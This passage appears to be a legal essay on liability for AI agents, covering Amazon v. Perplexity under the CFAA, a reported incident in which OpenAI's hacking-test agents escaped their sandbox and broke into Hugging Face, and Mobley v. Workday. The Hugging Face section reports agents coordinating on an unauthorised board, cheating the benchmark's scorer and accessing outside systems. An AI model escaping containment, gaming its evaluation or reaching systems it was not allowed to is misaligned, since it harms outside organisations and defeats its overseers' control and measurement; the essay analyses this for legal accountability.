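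Perplexity's case was similar. Comet's users had consented, Amazon had refused, and passwords protected the accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) points out that the user's permission was therefore not enough under Judge Chesney's ruling. But the court in *Power Ventures* focused mostly on authorisation and assumed that Power itself had accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity denied that it had accessed Amazon's, arguing that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

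The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit suspended it within days (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and then heard the appeal.

### The Ninth Circuit's answer

Judge Milan Smith, writing for three judges, began by acknowledging that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what an AI agent does. He distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court there had barely discussed access. He also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court found that a browser extension had not accessed Meta's servers because it only collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more, since it clicks and places orders, but like the extension, it involves no direct contact between its maker's servers and the website's. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) considers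 this the deciding fact.

The court then read the word "whoever" to mean a person. "However advanced the Assistant currently is," Smith wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The Assistant therefore could not be the one who accessed Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not mean that it had entered Amazon's servers. So it was the user who had entered the servers, with the Assistant's help.

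Smith supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied to Amazon's civil suit because the same words must mean the same thing in a prosecution. The court reasoned that if Perplexity had accessed Amazon unlawfully, prosecutors could also charge its users with helping, which Congress was unlikely to have wanted for people who were only shopping. Courts don't need lenity when a statute's wording is plain, so its use here suggests that the judges did not find "access" entirely plain.

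Amazon also relied on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" it to be accessed. The court accepted that this statute may be broader than the CFAA, but said it still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

This is the least convincing step in the opinion. Under California's definition, which EFF quotes in its brief, to "access" a computer includes to "instruct, cause input to, cause output from" it. Perplexity's instructions make the Assistant click, and each click sends input to Amazon. The user also causes that input, but this does not rule out Perplexity as a cause. The court may have feared that a wider reading would cover every browser maker, but an ordinary browser does not choose which link to follow.

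The court then turned to the remaining requirements for an injunction and found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It reasoned that customers who disliked shopping through the Assistant would blame the Assistant, not Amazon, because they had chosen to use it. Amazon had also offered little evidence of a security risk. The court added that an injunction would give shoppers less choice and hold back a new technology for no good reason.

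The court limited its ruling. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote, as quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The ruling covers only the question of "access", the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com, and the evidence so far. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

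### A definition from the firearms chapter

To define "whoever", the court cited 18 U.S.C. § 921(a)(1), which lists individuals, corporations, partnerships and similar bodies. That definition does not apply to the CFAA. The opening words of § 921 limit it to the criminal code's chapter on firearms, and the CFAA is in the chapter on fraud and false statements.

The CFAA itself defines "person", in § 1030(e)(12), as any individual, firm, corporation, educational or financial institution, governmental entity, or "legal or other entity". The court could have used this definition, but it would have had to explain why it applies to the offence, which uses the word "whoever". The CFAA mostly uses "person" for victims, including those who may sue. A strict reader would therefore turn to the Dictionary Act, which defines "whoever" for all federal statutes with nearly the same list as § 921.

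None of this would have changed the outcome. Everything named before "other entity" is a human or an organisation, so a lawyer would struggle to argue that the phrase includes software. The court's other authority, the *Cambridge English Dictionary*, defines "whoever" as "the person who", which doesn't settle what a person is. The general rule that software has no legal personality is what excludes the Assistant.

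More importantly, the definition could not decide the case alone. Amazon sued Perplexity, a corporation, and "whoever" covers corporations under any of these definitions. If the Assistant is a tool, somebody still has to be using it, and calling it a tool does not settle whether that is the customer or Perplexity. The law firm ZwillGen accordingly treats the ruling as two separate findings, that an AI agent is not a person and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon.

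The first finding rules out one argument for liability. If the Assistant could access a computer in its own right, Amazon might have argued that Perplexity was responsible for it, much as an employer is responsible for an employee. But the second finding is what clears Perplexity, and the court based it on how the system is built.

Suppose Perplexity moved the browser from the user's computer to its own servers. The user would still ask for printer ink, and the Assistant would still be a tool, not a person, but Perplexity's machines would now connect to Amazon's. The court did not decide such a case, and *Power Ventures*, which it distinguished but did not overrule, would help Amazon. The provider's liability may therefore depend on where the browser runs, even though the customer gets the same ink and Amazon suffers the same harm, if any.

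Who accesses a website cannot depend only on where the browser runs. Suppose a criminal takes control of a pensioner's computer and uses her browser to enter her bank account. Only her machine contacts the bank, but no court would hold that she accessed the account and the criminal did not. Unlike Comet's users, she never asked for the access. The ruling makes most sense if it depends both on the user asking the Assistant to go to Amazon and on the user's machine making the connection. Read this way, it offers little guidance when an agent enters a system that its user never mentioned.

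### Who was steering

Amazon's best argument was that the instructions came from Perplexity's servers. A customer may type one sentence and do nothing more, while Perplexity's models choose each page and click. Perplexity had also designed the system to do this after Amazon told it not to. At the hearing, Stockopedia reported, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy in which the user "is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's servers. He added that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", but he later joined the opinion in Perplexity's favour.

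Perplexity answered that building a browser and responding automatically to its users' prompts is not intentional access, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026). The court held that seeing the user's screen and instructing the Assistant do not amount to entry, and that the Assistant could not stand in for Perplexity because it is not a person, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

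EFF's reply was more technical, and the court praised it as the clearest account of the system. EFF explained that the agent looks like one program but is several, running on different computers and controlled by different parties. Perplexity's servers exchange information and instructions only with the user's machine, so in EFF's account Perplexity never enters Amazon's systems. EFF later read the ruling as finding that instructing the Assistant was not the kind of control that would make the access Perplexity's.

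A satellite navigation system works in a similar way. It tells a driver where to turn, and if the driver ends up on a private road, the driver is the trespasser. But a driver can see the road and ignore the directions, while a Comet user who has left the screen sees nothing, and the Assistant always follows the directions. The comparison is closer when the user has named Amazon, because then the user chose the site and Perplexity only worked out how to reach it.

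A vaguer request would make a harder case. If the user asks for the cheapest ink anywhere and Perplexity's model picks Amazon, the user has not chosen to enter Amazon's store. The user's browser still makes the connection, which may be enough for the Ninth Circuit. But it would be odd to hold that the user *intentionally* accessed a website that Perplexity's model selected. The court would then have to look more closely at what Perplexity intended, a question it could avoid in the actual case.

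### Since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" in its request, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, so the August ruling stands, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

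The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation is unproven, but the August ruling relied on a description of Comet that the court accepted at an early stage of the case. If evidence at trial showed that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the main reason for clearing Perplexity would no longer hold, though the finding that the Assistant is not a person would be unaffected.

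The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported the block. Users who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin observes that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

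Amazon also objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. If the storage and the browser are both on Meta's servers, Muse's case resembles *Power Ventures* more than Comet's does.

### Who is exposed now

Amazon's message to Muse's users went to the right people, because they have a contract with Amazon, and the Ninth Circuit confirmed that Amazon can enforce it. One customer's order of printer ink is unlikely to cause damage worth suing over, so Amazon's realistic sanction is to close the account.

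Users may also be liable under the CFAA themselves. The court wanted to spare them criminal liability as Perplexity's helpers, but it did so by holding that they are the ones who access Amazon. A user who tells the Assistant to shop there is a person who intentionally accesses a computer, so whether that user commits the offence depends only on authorisation. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against users.

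Most users probably do not violate the CFAA. They have accounts and passwords, so they are authorized to enter, and under *Power Ventures* a breach of a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. That changes if Amazon closes someone's account and that person returns through a relative's account, using an agent that hides its identity. Amazon might also argue that an on-screen message refuses permission, as Facebook's letter to Power did. The better answer is that the message withdraws the agent's permission and not the customer's, and the court has just held that the customer is the one entering. A civil suit would in any case require $5,000 in losses, though a prosecution for the basic offence would not.

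If that is right, nobody may have violated the CFAA when Comet shopped on Amazon. The users had permission to enter the site, and Perplexity, which had none, did not enter it. A company could then ignore an express ban without violating the CFAA by acting through its customers' computers. Amazon can still sue in contract or tort, so this is not yet a responsibility gap.

Providers whose own servers connect to a website are in a weaker position. Ropes & Gray warn them not to treat the ruling as a safe harbour, and expect the analysis to shift as agents need less direction from their users. Providers that don't connect to the website's servers also face some uncertainty. Goldman cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which the defendant supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the murky facts, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through its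 own internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won on several grounds. A provider becomes the one who acts somewhere between RMG and Perplexity, at a line Goldman calls "undefined and currently invisible".

Amazon's terms bind only those who have agreed to them, so a contract claim against Perplexity would require Amazon to show that Perplexity had agreed, for instance by opening an account, or that it had wrongfully led customers to break their own agreements. Such claims can succeed where a CFAA claim fails. hiQ won its CFAA argument about public web pages in April 2022, but the district court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and by December hiQ had consented to a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

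## The Hugging Face break-in: harm that no person intended

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Comet's users had told it to shop at Amazon, but nobody at OpenAI had told these agents to access Hugging Face. Liability under hacking law depends on whether somebody meant to get in. If nobody did, a prosecutor or victim needs another way to hold a legal person responsible.

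### What the agents did

OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at hacking. It gave them ExploitGym, a test made up of hundreds of real software flaws to exploit, and the goal of scoring as high as possible, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). To get an accurate result, OpenAI switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI instructed the agents to hack within an isolated test environment and did not instruct them to leave it or enter another company's systems.

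Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face itself discovered and stopped the intrusion, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because within four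 hours they had found a way to cheat and needed the scorer to accept it. Early accounts, including Mishcon de Reya's, had assumed that the agents were after the answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026) also records that at least one agent refused to join in and called what another was doing "malicious".

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its own models had entered three other organisations' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet.

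### Whose intent?

In the CFAA, the hacking statute Amazon relied on, "whoever" covers OpenAI as a corporation. It is also easier to say that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face than that Perplexity accessed Amazon, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own research environment and no customer had sent them. It is harder to show that OpenAI acted "intentionally", as the statute requires. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

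In federal criminal law, a corporation is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts sometimes add together what several employees knew, as the First Circuit did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but they are reluctant to establish intent that way. In any case, nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted access to Hugging Face. If an AI agent is a tool and not a person, as the Ninth Circuit said of Perplexity's Assistant, the agents' own aims do not count.

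A prosecutor's best answer is that a company intends what it sets its tool to achieve. OpenAI chose the goal, gave the agents the skill to pursue it, removed the filters and let the agents choose their methods. A collector who tells a thief to get a certain painting by any means can hardly deny intending the thief to break a window if necessary. The majority in *Quoine* reasoned somewhat similarly when it traced the output of B2C2's trading program to the programmer's purpose.

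But OpenAI told its agents to score well in a closed test, and the break-in defeated its purpose because cheating made the score useless as a measurement. The collector, by contrast, gets the painting and knows from the start that it belongs to someone else. The law treats people as acting knowingly if they are practically certain of a result, even one they do not want. OpenAI seems to have been aware of a risk at most, and running a known risk is recklessness. Without more evidence about what its staff knew, the defence has the better argument on intent.

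California's lawsuit against OpenAI may produce such evidence. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Missing the signs would be careless, but if somebody recognised them and left the agents running, a jury might infer that the person intended the agents to continue. For much the same reason, the majority in *Quoine* took into account knowledge gained after the program was written.

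Cohen and colleagues suggest another basis for liability, § 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which covers a person who accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world could be reckless. They may be right, but under this provision recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

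Their precedents do not remove this obstacle. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction after his self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers and damaged them. He had not meant to cause the damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker deliberately sent its customers' cars a software update that had unintended effects. The cases establish that a defendant need not direct each step a program takes, but neither program selected a target that its owner had never considered.

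In a June 2026 order, the president told the US Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but it cannot change what prosecutors must prove. Hugging Face would have the same problem in a civil suit under the Act, because it would also have to prove a violation.

English law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intent to secure unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya doubts that anyone in the OpenAI case had that intent. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of such harm should be an offence.

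### The innocent agent

A man who hands a child a poisoned drink to carry to his victim is guilty of murder, just as if he had carried it himself. The child is an "innocent agent", someone who performs the act but lacks the guilty mind. "Agent" here has an older meaning, which does not imply that the child has agreed to act for anyone. The doctrine seems to fit software well, because software can perform harmful acts and may be unable to have a guilty mind.

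The Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, makes a defendant responsible for the conduct of an "innocent or irresponsible person". Read literally, this excludes a program. The federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if "directly performed by him or another", so it does not require that a person perform the act. The difference should rarely matter, because a court can treat a program as the defendant's instrument, like a crowbar.

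The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed in 2010 that courts apply this idea, which he called perpetration-via-another, to people who program or use an AI to commit a crime. Under this doctrine, a criminal who tells an AI agent to break into Hugging Face is responsible for the break-in, even if the criminal leaves every technical decision to the agent.

The innocent-agent argument fails against OpenAI because the person behind the innocent agent must have the guilty mind. The man with the poison wants the victim dead. If he hands the child a drink that he ought to have known was poisonous, he may be guilty of a lesser crime based on carelessness, but he hasn't committed murder through the child. For the same reason, § 2(b) requires the defendant to cause the act "willfully".

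Hallevy also suggested holding programmers responsible for offences that are a natural and probable consequence of what they set up. Courts have applied a similar rule to accomplices, for instance when someone joins a planned robbery that leads to a killing. Applying the rule to OpenAI would extend it considerably, because OpenAI's test was lawful. Many criminal lawyers already think the rule punishes people for more than they chose.

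### Employers and their software

Hugging Face may care less about punishment than about who pays for the damage. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. If a human tester at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to find out how the test worked, Hugging Face could have argued that the tester was doing the job in a forbidden way, which is often enough to make the employer liable.

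The rule doesn't fit AI agents, for two reasons. First, an employee is a kind of legal agent, and a legal agent must be a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, describes computer programs in its commentary as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Second, the employee must have committed a wrong for which the employer can answer, and software cannot commit one because it owes nobody a duty.

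A reasonable argument for extending the rule anyway is that OpenAI, like an employer, chose the agents' task, stood to benefit from the results and could stop the work. Without the extension, if a company replaces its testers with software, anyone harmed by the work loses a claim that did not require proof that the company was careless. That gives companies a reason to automate their riskiest work.

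A court that accepted this argument would have to depart from the settled meaning of "employee", decide when a program acts within the scope of its "employment", and choose a standard of behaviour to apply to it. The court could ask what a careful human would have done, but many AI agents do things that no human could do. A legislature could make the change much more simply, by making whoever runs an AI agent liable for anything that would be a wrong if an employee had done it.

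Ordinary vicarious liability still matters, because the people who designed, approved and monitored the test were presumably OpenAI employees. If any of them was careless, OpenAI is liable for that carelessness, and Hugging Face does not have to prove that senior managers knew about it.

### Negligence

Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property, according to a California Legislature analysis. They can be liable without intending any harm. Hugging Face would need to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

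OpenAI would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, even if it said that it did isolate the test, that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and that nothing on this scale had happened before. As Blycha and colleagues argued, a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, and a company that isolates a hacking test has plainly foreseen that the hacking might spread beyond it.

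The argument would then be about whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough. Ryan Calo, a law professor, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that plaintiffs face a difficult task while the norms for safe AI development are still emerging. An expert for Hugging Face could not simply cite an accepted standard for containing hundreds of agents. But some of the alleged failures are obvious enough that a jury wouldn't need a specialised standard. It could ask why Hugging Face noticed the two-and-a-half-day attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents.

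Hugging Face also doesn't have to explain why the models behaved as they did. The law professor Anat Lior compares such cases to a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone knows what a car should do at a red light, but when models escape a supposedly sealed environment, whoever sealed it should likewise explain the escape.

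The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle than fault. Courts generally do not let people recover purely financial losses in negligence. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. Hugging Face's losses may be mostly staff time and the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. Its claim is stronger than those businesses' because the agents entered and interfered with its own systems, but a court would have to accept that this interference counts as damage to property.

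### Defective products and dangerous activities

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. It normally applies to products that a company has sold or supplied. At least one of the models in the break-in was unreleased, and OpenAI was using all of them for its own research. Hugging Face was therefore more like the neighbour of a factory where a prototype explodes than a bystander hit by a car with faulty brakes. Florida's separate lawsuit over ChatGPT includes a strict liability claim, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. That claim faces less difficulty on this point because ChatGPT is available to the public.

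The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers software supplied after 9 December 2026. Even if OpenAI had sold the models, a company like Hugging Face could not claim compensation under the directive, because only natural persons can.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies even when nothing is sold. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. Under the American Law Institute's modern summary, the activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk of *physical* harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous.

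Testing hundreds of hacking agents with the filters off is uncommon. OpenAI has also described misaligned behaviour as a challenge for every major AI lab, which a victim could cite as evidence that care alone does not remove the danger. A company that takes such a risk for its own benefit arguably ought to pay for any harm that results.

There are two serious objections to strict liability. First, the harm to Hugging Face was not obviously physical, though an attack on a hospital or power station might cause physical harm. Second, if proper isolation and monitoring would have prevented the break-in, as California alleges, the activity can be made reasonably safe and negligence is the appropriate rule. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. He is probably right about AI development in general, but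 a claim limited to testing offensive capabilities would have a better chance.

### The excuse that AB 316 removes

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants cannot argue in their defense that an AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. It rules out this defense for OpenAI, whose agents clearly fit the law's definition of AI. Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2026) gives that definition as machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs affecting physical or virtual environments.

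Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the bill, which she wrote, as a "simple but powerful guardrail". Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate. Subdivision (c) still allows any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the comparative fault of others. Legislators added this clarification in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed.

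It is hard to tell a forbidden defence from permitted evidence about causation. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, OpenAI presumably could not argue that the agents' own decision to attack broke the chain of causation between its test and the damage. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the escape, or that the maker of some flawed third-party software should bear part of the blame. It could also deny negligence by arguing that its precautions were reasonable, which does not depend on the agents' autonomy.

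AB 316 therefore removes a defence but doesn't create a claim. Hugging Face would still have to establish a duty of care, under section 1714 or elsewhere, and prove that OpenAI breached it. If a claim requires intent, Hugging Face must prove that too, so when OpenAI says that nobody there intended the break-in, it is disputing part of Hugging Face's case rather than raising a defence. A plaintiff might reply that this is the autonomy defence under another name, but nothing in the statute treats an AI's aims as the company's, and a legislature that wanted such a drastic result would probably have said so.

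The ban also does not help prosecutors, because it is in the Civil Code and refers to harm to "the plaintiff." As a state law, it cannot change the elements of a federal claim under the CFAA. It may mainly affect negligence cases in which a company would otherwise have told a jury that the machine caused the harm.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit avoids most of the problems above because it is about what OpenAI itself did and said. The complaint alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. At a press conference, Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading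 and Endangering the Public*).

The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is unusually broad here because it can cover statements that are likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but didn't follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports.

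The second claim is that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that the testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. OpenAI can answer that a break-in at one company did not interfere with a right belonging to everyone. Nuisance law traditionally dealt with things like blocked roads and foul air, but California courts have taken a broader view. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. It may therefore matter after all whether OpenAI knew of the danger, even if it did not know of a particular attack.

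California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, restitution, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted only 80 losses of control as violations, the penalties for both defendants would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading communication with the public. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson that were calculated that way. None of the penalty money would go to Hugging Face, which would need its own claim to recover its costs.

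OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports since July and strengthened its safeguards. It had also notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI had announced in August that it would isolate its tests more strictly, restrict internet access and monitor models' reasoning more closely (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). These steps may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary. They also show that more precautions were possible, although courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later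 improvements to prove earlier negligence.

As of early December 2026, the case is at its opening stage and the allegations are unproven. Separately, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states has demanded information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

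In the same month as Bonta, four nonprofit groups brought a wider suit under the same unfair competition statute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI, and alleges that none of them has a reliable method of controlling its systems. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. This may be difficult for groups whose main complaint is about future danger.

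California's law on the most capable AI models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. KQED found that it did not cover the break-in, because nobody was killed or injured and the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Bonta has had to rely instead on two much older and more general bodies of law.

### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

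The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They observe that many legal rules depend on intention, which current AI programs lack in the human sense, so a company might escape those rules by using software. They would judge the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI by objective standards. A court could presume that these people and companies intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, or hold them to a standard that ignores intention, such as reasonable care or strict liability.

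Ayres and Balkin argue that rules about intention exist partly to protect human freedom. An American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, because people might otherwise be afraid to discuss public affairs. A program has no such fear, so they compare a chatbot that defames someone to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. They want each company in the chain of production to have a reason to reduce the risk.

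For Hugging Face, a standard of reasonable care would largely repeat negligence law, but it could help the company if it were added to the CFAA. The Act lets victims claim the cost of responding to an offence, which they often cannot recover in negligence. If Congress allowed civil claims against companies whose lack of reasonable care led their AI agents to break into computers, Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in or that its losses were more than financial.

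Presumed intention is harder to defend, at least in a criminal case. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the jury might have understood the judge's instructions as requiring it to presume that the defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts. The prosecution must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. A jury may infer intent from the evidence, but no rule can require it to. It would also be unfair to give the same label to a company that failed to contain its agents and a criminal who sent agents to break in.

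Even in civil law, critics can object that liability can restrict the freedom of the people behind the software. A student whose research agent enters a private database is not in OpenAI's position, and strict liability could scare such users away from useful tools. Ayres and Balkin can answer that reasonable care requires less of a student than of a company testing hundreds of hacking agents, but that answer works only under a negligence rule. If OpenAI had taken every sensible precaution, Hugging Face would bear its own losses under negligence, while OpenAI would bear them under strict liability.

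The claim that AI programs lack intentions also looks weaker than it did in 2024. The agents in the break-in coordinated for days to pursue a goal, and one recognised the conduct as malicious. Some philosophers would call that intention, and a court might eventually agree. Such a ruling would not help Hugging Face much, because the agents have no money and nobody can sue them unless the law makes them legal persons. The scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay have explored that possibility.

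A legislature could create a separate offence of recklessly running a system that breaks into other people's computers, with a lower penalty than for deliberate hacking. Prosecutors would have to prove that people at the company knew of a serious risk and ran the test anyway. In OpenAI's case, that would depend on how its staff interpreted the warning signs in the weeks before the attack.

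## Hiring software as an employer's agent: Mobley v. Workday

Under US employment law, a company can be liable for a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody there intended it to. The duty falls mainly on employers, but many of them now buy the software that sorts their applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California has to decide whether Workday, which sells such software, can be liable as the employers' "agent".

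Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting platform and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. He alleges that Workday's software can infer protected traits from details like an applicant's college and graduation year. Workday disputes nearly all of this. When its lawyers questioned Mobley under oath, he could document or recall only 20 of the jobs.

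### Why Mobley sued the vendor

Mobley relies on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, and on two parallel statutes, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). All three prohibit discrimination by an "employer", defined as a person with at least 15 employees (20 under the ADEA) or "any agent" of such a person. None defines "agent". The statutes also regulate "employment agencies", businesses that regularly find workers for employers.

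In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He could have sued any of them, but an employer that rejected him once could offer many innocent explanations, and one rejection does not establish a pattern. Workday was the only company involved in every application. The court later compared his rejections to a case in which a hundred qualified applicants with his characteristics all failed to get a job with the same employer.

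Mobley's main claim is disparate impact. He has to identify a specific hiring practice and show that it causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group, but he does not have to show that anyone intended that result.

### The rulings of 2024

In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because Mobley had not alleged enough facts to show that Workday was an employment agency, but she let him amend it, according to Proskauer. He added the theories that Workday was an "indirect employer" or an employer's agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these statutes, filed a brief supporting him, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

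In July 2024, Lin ruled on the new complaint in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She rejected the employment agency theory for good, because an employment agency "procures" employees, meaning it finds them, and Mobley had found the jobs himself before dealing with Workday.

The agent theory succeeded. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that an outside company is an employer's agent if the employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated it to Workday. Lin did not need to consider the indirect employer theory.

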